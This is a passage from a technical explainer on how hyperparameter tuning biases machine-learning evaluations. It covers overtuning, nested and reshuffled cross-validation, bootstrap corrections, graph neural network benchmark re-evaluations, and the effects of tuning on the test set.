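When the researcher uses fold 1 as validation data, the excess of 6.4 points raises only that fold's score. The reported average over the five folds is therefore too high by 6.4/5, or about 1.3 points. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the average is too high by 0.4 points.

With an inner validation part, the 200 lucky examples are scattered over folds 2 to 5. Each is a test example once, and together they again make up a fifth of all test examples, so the average is too high by at most about the same 1.3 points. The excess should be smaller in practice, because the models in those splits train on different data and won't repeat all of the lucky predictions.

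Tuning on all five folds and reporting the winning configuration's average on those same folds inflates the result more than tuning on one fold does. The standard error of an average over 1,000 examples is smaller than that over 200 by a factor of $\sqrt5$, so the excess falls from 6.4 points to 6.4/√5, or 2.8 points, but it now affects the whole average instead of a fifth of it. Tuning on all five folds is still more likely to find the best configuration, because it compares configurations on 1,000 examples instead of 200.

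A clean test score does not show whether tuning picked a poor configuration. Suppose one of the 50 configurations has a true accuracy of 82% and the other 49 have 80%. With 200 validation examples and independent errors, the researcher picks the best one only about 8% of the time, and the chosen configuration has an average true accuracy of 80.2%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance rises to about one half and the average to 81.0%. A clean test would measure these accuracies without inflating them, but both are below the 82% that the method can reach. A rival method with only one sensible setting loses no accuracy this way.

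Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that the chosen hyperparameters can depend heavily on which examples are in a small validation set. They generated artificial two-class data, for which they could compute the true error of any classifier. They kept one training set of 256 examples fixed and tuned two hyperparameters on each of 100 validation sets, so any variation in the chosen settings came from the validation data. With 64 examples per validation set, the settings were widely scattered, and the resulting classifiers ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With 256 examples, the settings clustered around the best ones.

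### Overtuning and the validation-test gap

The longer a search runs, the more likely it is to find settings that score well by chance. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot tuned a more flexible classifier on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each, reducing its cross-validation error step by step. On average, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps, then slowly rose while the cross-validation error kept falling.

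Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave this effect a formal definition. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the configuration with the lowest validation error among the first $t$ that a search has tried. Write $\mathrm{val}(\lambda)$ for a configuration's validation error and $\mathrm{test}(\lambda)$ for its true error, which researchers estimate on separate test data. Then

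$$\text{overtuning}_t=\mathrm{test}(\lambda_t^*)-\min_{s\le t}\mathrm{test}(\lambda_s^*)$$

$$\text{validation-test gap}_t=\mathrm{test}(\lambda_t^*)-\mathrm{val}(\lambda_t^*)$$

Overtuning is the amount by which the current winner is worse than the best earlier winner. The gap, which Schneider and colleagues call meta-overfitting, is the amount by which the validation score flatters the current winner. An invented search shows the difference:

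| Trial that produced a new winner | Validation error | True error | Gap | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% | 2 points | 0 |
| 8 | 25% | 27% | 2 points | 0 |
| 40 | 22% | 29% | 7 points | 2 points |

The researcher should have stopped before trial 40 but could not have known this from the validation errors. To compare different searches, Schneider and colleagues divide the overtuning by the largest true improvement over the first configuration. Here the result is 2/(32 − 27), or 0.4, so the search lost 40% of what it had gained. A value above 1, which they call severe overtuning, means the final configuration is worse than the first.

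A gap can exist without overtuning. If every validation error is five points too low, the order of the configurations stays the same and the search still picks the best one. A growing gap can also be harmless, as long as each new winner is truly better than the last. But overtuning cannot occur unless some winner has a gap. Tuning can still be worthwhile when overtuning occurs. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a search that passes over a configuration with 20% error and ends with one at 22%, which is still better than an untuned method at 35%.

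Overtuning varied widely across seven published collections of tuning runs: FCNet, LCBench, PD1, TabZilla, TabRepo, one from Grinsztajn and colleagues, and one from Nagler and colleagues. All seven record both validation and test scores for many configurations, tried at random or from a fixed grid. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and about 70%, including those, had relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% had severe overtuning. FCNet had almost none, while in TabRepo and the collection from Nagler and colleagues, more than half of the runs had some overtuning and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

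These percentages exclude the runs, about 38.5% of the total, in which the search never improved the test score by at least 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Schneider and colleagues left them out because dividing by an improvement close to zero gives a meaningless result. The severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all runs. The share of searches that did harm may be higher, because some of the excluded searches may also have ended with a configuration worse than the first.

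To find out what drives overtuning, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 runs from the collection by Nagler and colleagues, each with 500 random configurations. The runs covered every combination of four learning methods, three metrics, three dataset sizes and four ways of validating, on ten sources of data. The table shows the coefficients of their statistical models, converted into factors. The middle column gives the change in the odds of any overtuning, and the right-hand column gives the change in its relative size when it occurs.

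| Change | Odds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | ×0.53 | ×0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one holdout | ×0.75 | ×0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of one holdout | ×0.62 | ×0.61 |
| AUC instead of accuracy | ×2.1 | ×0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | ×1.2 | ×0.46 |
| CatBoost instead of the elastic net | ×5.0 | ×15 |

More data and more thorough validation help, as expected from the standard error calculation. Tuning on one fold amounts to using a single holdout, which did worst of the validation methods. Using AUC or log loss instead of accuracy made overtuning more frequent, but milder when it occurred. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and log loss penalises confident wrong predictions.

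CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, has the most striking factors in the table. It is far more flexible than the elastic net, a linear model with few ways to fit the peculiarities of a validation set, but this may not explain the whole factor of 15. If CatBoost already works well in its first configuration, the possible improvement is small, and dividing by it makes the relative overtuning look large. Schneider and colleagues warn about this weakness of their measure in general. They also describe the analysis as exploratory, and they assume in their models that each factor has the same effect whatever the others are.

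### Reusing settings on real benchmarks

For the leak itself, the best evidence comes from the second half of the paper by Cawley and Talbot. They examined a popular suite of 13 datasets, most of which come with 100 ready-made splits into training and test data. Tuning in every split was once too expensive, so researchers commonly tuned in the first five, took the median of each hyperparameter, and used these values in all 100. Cawley and Talbot compared this with tuning separately in each split, for three classifiers that work on similar principles. These are the average error rates on the heart-disease dataset:

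| Classifier | Tuned in every split | Median of the first five splits |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 16.67% | 16.40% |
| Kernel logistic regression | 16.81% | 16.12% |
| Kernel ridge regression | 16.73% | 15.72% |

The three classifiers are within 0.14 points of each other when all are tuned in every split. With the median settings, kernel ridge regression improves by a full point and the Gaussian process by only 0.27. A paper that used the median settings for its own kernel ridge regression but tuned the other two in every split would have reported that kernel ridge regression was clearly better. Over all 13 datasets, kernel ridge regression was significantly better at the 95% level in such a mixed comparison, although the three classifiers have nearly the same average rank when all are tuned in every split.

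Using the median for all three classifiers does not fully solve the problem, because the bias differed between them. On five of the 13 datasets, the bias favoured kernel ridge regression over the Gaussian process by a statistically significant amount. On most of the other datasets the bias was far smaller than on the heart data, and on two of them the median settings made kernel ridge regression slightly worse.

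The full point on the heart data reflects more than leakage. When Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment on artificial data with no overlap between any of the training and test sets, the median settings still gave a lower error, because the median of five noisy choices is usually better than any single one. Someone who reuses the configuration from just one split gets the leakage without this benefit. The error reported in the artificial experiment is still misleading, because a user with one training set could not take the median of five independent choices.

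Cawley and Talbot also tested the simpler practice of tuning once on the entire dataset, often in a preliminary study, and then running ten-fold cross-validation with the settings fixed. For kernel ridge regression, which had only two hyperparameters to tune, this made the error look lower on all 13 datasets than tuning inside each fold did. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 points.

### Preprocessing as hidden tuning

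A list of 50 configurations rarely includes everything the researcher tried. Before training, somebody has to decide how to fill in missing values, whether to take logarithms, where to cut off outliers and which features to keep. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, argue that these decisions are hyperparameters too. They say that people who build prediction models often try several options by hand and keep what works without realising that this is tuning, and then neither report it nor account for it when they evaluate the model.

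If the researcher in the example also tried four ways of preparing the data with each configuration, there would be 200 candidates instead of 50. By the same formula, the expected excess on the validation data would rise from 6.4 to 7.8 points, or from 2.0 to 2.5 with correlated errors. Leakage is a bigger worry than this modest increase, because researchers typically prepare the data before they split it. A researcher who chose how to fill in missing values by looking at scores on all 1,000 examples has no clean fold left, however carefully they split the data for later tuning.

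This differs from fitting a preprocessing step on all the data, for example by computing the average used to fill in missing values from training and test examples together. Textbooks warn against that as well. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured both mistakes on up to 2,047 tabular datasets, mostly with logistic regression and random forests. Fitting steps such as scaling on all the data never raised the AUC by as much as 0.005. Steps that use the labels can raise it more. Replacing each category with the average label of its members raised it by 0.021.

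Choosing the best of ten configurations by their test scores raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average. Part of this gain is real, because Roth compared the winner with a configuration picked at random, and the best of ten is usually better than a random one. On samples of 10,000 examples, where little noise should remain, the difference was still 0.039. Picking the best of ten seeds for the same configuration measures luck more directly. It raised the AUC by 0.137 with 50 examples, by 0.059 with 2,000 and by only 0.005 with 10,000, although the last figure comes from a smaller group of large datasets.

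### When one fold still ranks the methods correctly

If two methods each try 50 configurations on the same fold, and the errors correlate at 0.9 between configurations of the same method, the best configuration of each looks about 2.0 points better than it is, and the methods' ranking does not change. If one method tries only five, its best configuration looks 1.0 points better than it is, so the other method gains a one-point advantage on that fold by luck.

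A larger validation set also helps. With 20,000 examples instead of 200, the standard error is a tenth as large, and the best of 50 configurations looks at most 0.6 points better than it is. This supports Raschka's view that a holdout is fine for large datasets. As with unequal tuning, the harm is smaller when the methods are not very sensitive to their hyperparameters.

A single split can also rank two methods wrongly if the true difference between them is small compared with the variation between splits. On one of the datasets that Cawley and Talbot used, the Gaussian process had an average error of 10.41% and kernel logistic regression 10.57%. The Gaussian process won on 64 of the 100 splits and kernel logistic regression on 36. Even with clean tuning, a researcher with only one split would have had about a one-in-three chance of reporting the opposite order.

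Tuning on one fold affects noisy and flexible methods most, and it can help or hurt them depending on whether the test data were also used for tuning. Suppose two methods have the same true accuracy and 50 configurations each. The configurations' errors correlate at 0.9 in the steadier method and at 0.5 in the more erratic one. On the validation fold, the top-scoring configuration looks 2.0 points too good for the steady method and 4.5 points too good for the erratic one. If fold 1 serves as both validation and test data, the erratic method gains an undeserved lead of 0.5 points in the five-fold average. On a test set that was not used for tuning, it has no such lead and may well fall behind, because the researcher is more likely to have picked one of its poorer configurations.

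Cawley and Talbot found such a loss on their real datasets. They ran kernel ridge regression with two versions of its kernel, the function that measures how similar two examples are. The simple version has one scale for all features, and the flexible one has a separate scale for each. The simple kernel is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible kernel could never do worse. But the simple kernel had a significantly lower test error on most of the 13 datasets, and the flexible one on only one. On the heart data, the flexible kernel scored better on the tuning criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but had a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple kernel.

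Reused settings can hide this weakness. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot tuned kernel ridge regression on random splits of the training data, with nine parts for training and one for validation, and varied the number of splits. With five or fewer splits, the tuning was so noisy that kernel ridge regression ranked clearly behind the other two classifiers when they tuned separately for each training set. Most of this disadvantage disappeared when they instead reused the median settings from the first five training sets, a biased procedure that helped the least reliable tuning most.

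## Nested, repeated and reshuffled validation

Nested cross-validation keeps all the test scores clean by tuning afresh in every outer split. With $K$ outer folds, it works like this:

1. Set outer fold $i$ aside as test data.
2. Split the remaining data into inner folds. For each inner fold, train every configuration on the others and score it on the one left out.
3. Pick the configuration with the best average inner score, $\hat\lambda_i$.
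4. Train $\hat\lambda_i$ on all the data outside fold $i$ and score it on fold $i$.
5. Do this for every outer fold and average the $K$ scores.
6. If somebody needs a model to use, run the search once more on all the data and train the winner on everything.

With $J$ inner folds, $C$ configurations and $R$ final runs per outer fold, steps 1 to 5 take $K(JC+R)$ training runs. In the earlier example of five folds and 50 configurations, with the four remaining folds as inner folds and one final run, computing the score takes 5 × (4 × 50 + 1) = 1,005 runs. Step 6 adds 5 × 50 + 1 = 251, for a total of 1,256. Tsamardinos and colleagues give the general count for this set-up as $K^2C+K+1$. Ordinary cross-validation with tuning needs only the 251 runs of step 6.

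Some of that work is duplicated, because a model trained without folds 1 and 2 can be used both when fold 1 is the test fold and when fold 2 is. There are only 15 ways to leave out one or two of five folds, so a researcher who stores the results needs 15 × 50 + 1 = 751 runs.

### What the nested score measures

In the notation used earlier for cross-validation, the nested score is

$$\hat R^{\mathrm{nested}}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i}\ell\big(\hat f^{(i)}_{\hat\lambda_i}(x_j),\,y_j\big)$$

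The configuration $\hat\lambda_i$ has an index because each outer fold has its own search. One search might pick a learning rate of 0.001 and the next 0.003, since they use different training data and the validation scores are noisy enough to change the ranking of two similar configurations. The average therefore estimates how well the method performs when tuned this way on 800 examples, not how well any single configuration or model performs, and this is the quantity needed to compare tuned methods.

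The model to use comes from step 6. None of the $K$ models is kept, though Tsamardinos and colleagues write that students often ask which one they should keep. The step 6 model is trained on all 1,000 examples, so the nested score usually slightly underestimates its performance.

Nested cross-validation gives a better estimate of performance, but it doesn't produce a better model. Step 6 runs the same search as ordinary cross-validation, so with the same folds it selects the same configuration, however much computation the outer loop used.

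### Graph neural networks under one protocol

A *graph* is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. *Graph neural networks* compute a description of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. In graph classification, they combine these descriptions to label the whole graph. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda and colleagues, 2019) re-evaluated five such networks on four chemical and five social datasets.

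They first read the original papers and code, and found something wrong or unclear for every network:

- GIN's published results were validation accuracies, as its developers openly stated.
- DGCNN's developers tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs on one random fold and reused them in all the others. They also averaged ten rounds of cross-validation for DGCNN but not for its competitors.
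- DiffPool's scores could have come from validation or test data. Its code drew new random splits on every run.
- ECC's settings were fixed in advance, with no account of how anyone had chosen them.
- GraphSAGE's developers had never applied it to graph classification, yet the DiffPool and GIN papers both printed scores for it without the code.

Errica and colleagues call DGCNN's shortcut "still acceptable" and worry only that it may produce poor settings. That judgment seems too lenient given Cawley and Talbot's experiments on reused settings.

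For their own comparison, Errica and colleagues used ten outer folds, and tuned within each on a single 90/10 holdout instead of inner folds. They then trained the chosen configuration three times to average out unlucky starting weights. All methods had the same splits and node features. The grids contained 32 to 72 configurations, so each method needed between 10 × (32 + 3) = 350 and 10 × (72 + 3) = 750 runs per dataset and choice of features, and the total exceeded 47,000. Ten inner folds would have required ten times as many tuning runs, and some single runs of ECC already exceeded their 72-hour limit.

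They also added baselines that ignore the edges. On three of the chemical datasets, the baseline in effect counts the nodes of each type and passes the counts to a small neural network. On ENZYMES it processes each node separately before adding up the results. These are the average test accuracies:

| Dataset | Baseline without edges | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|
| D&D | 78.4 | 76.6 (DGCNN) |
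| PROTEINS | 75.8 | 73.7 (DiffPool) |
| ENZYMES | 65.2 | 59.6 (GIN) |
| NCI1 | 69.8 | 80.0 (GIN) |

On the first three datasets, the scores have standard deviations of 3.5 to 6.4 points, so the baseline's small leads on D&D and PROTEINS don't establish that it is better. Still, five published architectures had no visible advantage on those two datasets over a method that doesn't use the graph structure. On NCI1, however, even a baseline with 10,000 hidden units could fit only about 67% of the training data, while GIN fitted nearly all of it, so the edges carry information that GIN uses.

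The choice of input features also changed the ranking. The social datasets have no node features, and Errica and colleagues tested the methods on them with and without each node's degree (its number of connections) as an input. On IMDB-BINARY without degrees, GraphSAGE came first with 69.9% and the baseline last with 50.7%. With degrees, the baseline rose to 70.8%, just behind GIN at 71.2%, and GraphSAGE fell to fourth.

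The weak point of this protocol is the small inner holdout. ENZYMES has 600 graphs, but each configuration was chosen by its accuracy on only 54 of them. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error on 54 graphs is 6.7 percentage points. Selection did not inflate the test scores, but some of the networks may have run with poor settings.

### What later graph studies found

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs*, extended the same framework to 16 datasets. On about half of them, graph methods beat simple baselines by only a small margin or not at all. The baseline again came out ahead on PROTEINS, but this time it lost on ENZYMES, with 29.7% against 41.8% for GIN. Errica and colleagues had given every method 18 additional node features on ENZYMES, which Li and colleagues apparently did not. This probably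 explains the reversal, because a baseline that ignores the edges does well only if the nodes themselves are informative.

*Application of Graph Neural Networks and graph descriptors for graph classification* (Adamczyk, 2022) found that molecular fingerprints beat graph networks in most cases. This is weaker evidence against using molecular structure, because many fingerprints encode small pieces of the molecule, not just its atoms.

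Results are similar for labeling single nodes. In *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024), a thoroughly tuned plain neural network matched or nearly matched most graph methods on four standard datasets. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) complain in a position paper on graph benchmarks that researchers still tune new architectures but not the baselines. They cite Tönshoff and colleagues, who found that poor hyperparameters had exaggerated the lead of graph transformers on a popular benchmark.

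These habits have persisted. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. Of the papers that report results on the Cornell dataset, 57.3% contain no graph method that beats the best known plain network. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, since the best of many published scores is partly due to luck. Still, Cornell and similar old datasets with known faults appeared in 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five common groups of benchmarks.

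### Cheaper procedures and what each corrects

Researchers who don't have enough compute for nesting have several alternatives, but they solve different problems. Some make the choice of configuration less noisy, and others correct the score or save computation. The table counts training runs, including one for the final model, for 1,000 examples and 50 configurations.

| Procedure | Runs | What it improves over one fixed holdout |
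|---|---|---|
| New holdout split for each configuration | 51 | often the choice |
| Holdout repeated five times | 251 | the choice |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 251 | the choice, a little more |
| The same with bootstrap correction | 251 | the choice and the score |
| The same with early dropping | under 251 | the choice and the score |
| Nested cross-validation | 1,256 | the choice and the score |

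*Repeated holdout* averages each configuration's score over several random splits. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, derive how much this helps on large samples. Relative to cross-validation, which uses every example for validation exactly once, the variance of a score from $M$ holdouts that each validate on a share $\alpha$ of the data is

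$$1+\frac{1-\alpha}{M\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, this gives 5 for one holdout and 1.8 for five. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points with one holdout, 1.7 with five, and 1.3 with five-fold cross-validation, which takes the same number of runs as five holdouts. Cross-validation is better because random splits leave some examples untested and test others more than once, unless the researcher needs the option to stop after any number of splits.

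Repeating cross-validation with new folds can also help. Tsamardinos and colleagues compared ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation with nested cross-validation, which takes about as many training runs. The repeated version uses the extra runs to choose the configuration, rather than to estimate performance as nesting does. With 40 or more examples, it produced better final models on seven of nine datasets and mixed results on the other two.

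### A new split for every configuration

Tuning software normally scores all configurations on the same split. Nagler and colleagues found that drawing a new split for each configuration, called *reshuffling*, often leads to a better final model.

This is surprising, because in the earlier example with one better configuration among 50, the researcher found that configuration far more often when the errors were strongly correlated. Reshuffling a 20% holdout multiplies the correlation by 0.2, from 0.9 to 0.18, so in that example the researcher would find the better configuration less often.

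Configurations with similar hyperparameters, such as learning rates of 0.010 and 0.011, tend to share more errors than dissimilar ones. An unlucky fixed split can therefore make every good configuration look bad at once, while a whole region of poorer ones looks good. Using a fresh split for each configuration makes it less likely that all the good ones will look bad together. According to the theory, reshuffling helps when many configurations are almost equally good and the noise is not too strongly correlated, but not when one configuration is clearly the best.

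Nagler and colleagues tested this in the tuning runs that Schneider and colleagues later analysed for overtuning. When the search optimised AUC, a reshuffled holdout gave final models about as good as those from five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs. Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation, which uses all the examples however they are divided. Reshuffling also narrowed the gap between random search and two more sophisticated search methods, so the choice of splits may matter more than the choice of search algorithm.

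The benefit of reshuffling depends on the metric. With log loss, it rarely helped and usually did harm on small samples. All the experiments used tabular data with two classes, so they provide little evidence about large image or language models. Reshuffling also makes the winning score less trustworthy, because the score owes more to luck when errors are less correlated. By the formula for the best of 50, it would be 5.8 points too high at a correlation of 0.18, compared with 2.0 at 0.9. Anyone who reshuffles therefore needs separate test data for the reported result.

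### Correcting the score without new training

Tsamardinos and colleagues proposed a correction that reuses the predictions from ordinary cross-validation. Each configuration has made one prediction for every example while that example was held out, which gives a table of 1,000 rows and 50 columns. The *bootstrap correction* then works in three steps:

1. Draw 1,000 rows at random with replacement. On average this picks about 63% of the different rows, some of them several times.
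2. Find the configuration with the lowest loss on the drawn rows, and record its loss on the rows that were not drawn.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times and average the recorded losses.

The rows in the second step were not used to pick the winner, so any luck that helped it get picked doesn't carry over to them. The method only shuffles stored predictions and trains no models. The middle 95% of the recorded losses also serves as a confidence interval.

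An older correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani takes as little computation but can greatly overestimate the error when folds are small. For each fold, it subtracts the lowest loss of any configuration from the loss of the overall winner, then adds the average difference to the winner's estimated loss. If each fold holds one example, some configuration nearly always gets it right, so the correction can double the estimated error rate, for example from 70% to 140%.

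In simulations, cross-validation scores for tuned models were up to 17 points too high, while nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. Bootstrap-corrected accuracies were on average 1.3 points lower than the nested ones, and the largest gap was 3.4 points, with only 20 examples. Nested cross-validation and the bootstrap correction both had low bias on samples from nine real datasets, with 610 configurations. The confidence intervals were mostly too wide, but on two datasets with 500 examples the true performance was usually above the interval.

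*Early dropping* uses the same table of predictions to decide which configurations to abandon. After each fold, it repeatedly resamples the rows collected so far and removes any configuration that does worse than the current leader in more than 99% of the resamples. With 500 examples and ten folds, this typically cut the number of models by a factor of two to five. The final models lost at most 1.4% of their performance, and they lost none on five of the eight datasets.

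With 100 examples or fewer, the loss reached 9%. A fold then contains at most ten examples, and the procedure often dropped more than 95% of the configurations after one or two folds. Tsamardinos and colleagues advise waiting until there are at least 50 predictions per configuration before dropping any.

### Is nesting needed to choose a classifier?

Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that people who just want a good classifier can skip the outer loop. Inflated scores don't affect the choice if they are inflated equally for every candidate. Cawley also co-wrote the best-known warning about biased tuning, so he knew about the problem.

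They tested 12 learning algorithms on 115 two-class datasets, splitting each dataset randomly in half six times. On one half, they chose an algorithm twice, once with ordinary (or "flat") cross-validation and once with nested cross-validation, and they compared the accuracy of the two choices on the other half. Both procedures chose the same algorithm in 62% of cases, and in 71% when the candidates were only the three strongest algorithms. Nested scores are noisy too, so when the choices differ, flat cross-validation hasn't necessarily chosen badly.

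When the choices differed, the accuracies were usually close. Wainer and Cawley called a difference irrelevant if it was smaller than the typical error of the nested estimate itself, and on average the differences were 0.4 points below that threshold. This standard is generous on small datasets, where the estimates can be far off. Always using random forest, without any selection, still failed this standard, exceeding the threshold by 1.1 points on average.

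Wainer and Cawley tested only algorithms with one to three hyperparameters, and they are less confident in their conclusion when the algorithms being compared have very different numbers of hyperparameters, as with the flexible kernel that scored well in tuning but badly in testing. They also say that the result does not apply to scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. For that purpose the choice of procedure matters, because in the full rankings gradient boosting came first by the flat scores but third by the nested ones, behind random forest and a support vector machine. It had one more hyperparameter than either, which probably let it fit the validation data more closely.

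The dispute is therefore smaller than the title suggests. A hospital that needs one good classifier loses little by using flat cross-validation, provided it doesn't report the winning score as the classifier's expected performance. But a paper's results table ranks methods, and flat cross-validation scores can get that ranking wrong.

### Choosing a procedure

For *small datasets*, up to about a thousand examples, nested cross-validation is the natural choice for a published comparison, repeated with different divisions into folds if possible. Training is usually fast at this size. Logistic regression took 1.56 seconds per run in the sentiment experiment, so 1,256 runs would take 33 minutes. Tsamardinos and colleagues would use their bootstrap correction instead, and it is a good substitute when training is slower. However, they tested how well it estimates the performance of one selected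 model, not whether it ranks competing methods correctly.

Cross-validation with five or ten folds is safer than leaving out one example at a time. Suppose a dataset has ten positive and ten negative examples. Leaving out a positive one leaves 9 of 19 positive, and leaving out a negative one leaves 10 of 19, so a model that predicts the training average gives every positive example a lower score than every negative one. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) found in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23 on random data, where a fair test gives 0.5. This bias also favours configurations with too little regularisation, and it can affect nested cross-validation through the inner loop. Using folds with exactly the same class proportions avoids it, as does removing one training example of the class opposite to the held-out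 example each time.

For *large datasets*, one validation set and one untouched test set are normally enough. A configuration is unlikely to score best on a large validation set by luck alone, and the separate test set prevents any remaining selection luck from inflating the reported score. The computation saved is better used to run more configurations and seeds.

When training takes a lot of compute and data are limited, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends compromising by narrowing the search while keeping the assessment data out of it, because that separation matters more than additional folds. For penalised regression, *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) offers a shortcut that replaces the 3,000 fits of a related nested procedure with one fit and some matrix algebra.

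Neural networks have no such shortcut. With 50 runs per method, a researcher could use five outer folds and try nine configurations in each, with one final run per fold, or use a single outer split, try 47 configurations and train the best one three times. The first plan is better when the method has few important settings and the data vary a lot between splits. If the method needs a thorough search, the second is better, provided the test set is large enough for one split to be reliable. Using five inner folds inside five outer folds would rule out tuning, because 50 runs would cover only one configuration.

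## What tuning on the test set does to scores and rankings

Nested cross-validation and a separate holdout both keep the test data out of the tuning. In much well-known work, researchers instead tune on the same data they use to report results, often because benchmark organisers withhold the test labels. Researchers who use ImageNet or the GLUE language-understanding tasks then have only one labelled split outside the training data, and they use it for both purposes.

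*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives several examples of the practice. The official PyTorch example for ImageNet scores the model on the validation split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint, which is a form of tuning because the length of training is a hyperparameter. The code for three well-known image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, prints scores on that split under the name "test". On GLUE, the code for the language model RoBERTa keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reports that same accuracy.

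### When every method is tuned on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues measured the damage on five classification benchmarks. MNIST-1D is a small artificial relative of a handwritten-digit dataset, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. The other three are GLUE tasks: RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. They tested eight architectures on each benchmark. A single run went like this:

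1. Draw a training set from the pooled data with replacement, and divide the examples that were never drawn equally into validation and test data.
2. Draw 30 random configurations, each with its own seed, and train a model with each.
3. Find the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compare their test scores.

The difference in step 3 is the inflation, which can't be negative because both models come from the same 30 models. With 30 runs per architecture, the experiment required training 5 × 8 × 30 × 30 = 36,000 models.

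The right-hand columns of the table show how many of the eight architectures overtook a rival, based on averages over the 30 runs. In the "alone" column, one architecture is tuned on the test data and its rivals on validation data.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Inflation (points) | Overtook, alone | Overtook, all test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
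| RTE | 509 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 | 1 |

Eighteen of 40 architectures moved up a place in the ranking when each was the only one tuned on the test data, but only 2 of 40 moved up when all of them were tuned on it. The top-ranked architecture stayed the same on every benchmark.

In both exceptions, two methods with adjacent ranks swapped places. On MRPC, MobileBERT led ELECTRA-small by 0.30 points after tuning on the validation set. Tuning on the test set raised MobileBERT's score by 1.25 points and ELECTRA-small's by 1.58, and that 0.33-point difference was just enough to reverse their order. Elsewhere, the inflation mostly cancelled out when methods were compared, as it does when equally tuned methods share one validation fold.

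Tuning on the test set gave the same test score as tuning on the validation set in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs and 41% of the MNIST-1D runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration. Where test tuning did raise the CIFAR-10 score, the gain was due to luck. On 2,000 new images that other researchers had collected to match CIFAR-10, the test-tuned models averaged 86.12% and the validation-tuned models 86.16%.

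For 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the effect is mild. This comparison is lenient, because averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation but not inflation. For example, BERT-base on RTE has an inflation of 1.75 points and a standard deviation of 2.43, but the average of 30 runs has a standard error of only 2.43/√30 ≈ 0.44 points, a quarter of the inflation.

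### How far the finding reaches

Many of the architectures already had widely separated scores. The best one on CIFAR-10 led the runner-up by 0.68 points, about six times the inflation from test tuning, and Fregonara and colleagues concede that the unchanged ranking there is weak evidence. Papers that propose a new method often claim a lead of a point or less. On RTE, the inflation differed by up to 1.5 points between architectures, so such a small lead could come from test tuning even if every method were tuned on the test set.

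The stable rankings are also averages over 30 runs, while most papers use only one split. Within a single run, tuning everything on the test data reordered an average of between 1.0 (CIFAR-10) and 3.6 (MRPC) of the 28 pairs of architectures. Two validation-tuned rankings from different runs disagreed on more pairs, between 2.5 and 7.2, so the choice of split is the bigger concern when a paper has only one.

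All the searches were random and had equal budgets. Random search is the mildest case, because the configurations do not depend on earlier test scores. For $T$ models trained without any use of the $n$ test examples, a standard bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ for all of them at once:

$$|\text{test accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 30 models, MRPC's 750 test examples and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 6.9 points, far above the inflation that occurred. Ten times as many models would raise it only to 7.9. The limit does not apply to an *adaptive* search, which uses each score to decide what to try next. For two-class problems, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case inflation after $k$ adaptive queries is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, so ten times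 as many queries make it about three times as large. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation or tuning by hand might inflate scores more. They also tested only image and text classification.

They advise that a new paper may compare its test-tuned results with older test-tuned results if it discloses the test tuning. This is sensible as long as both sides had similar tuning budgets, but few papers report their budgets.

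### One test-tuned model among honest ones

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, studied a benchmark where tuning on the test set is easy and advantageous. The Therapeutics Data Commons runs 22 public leaderboards for predicting how the body handles a drug and whether the drug is toxic, and anyone can download the test labels.

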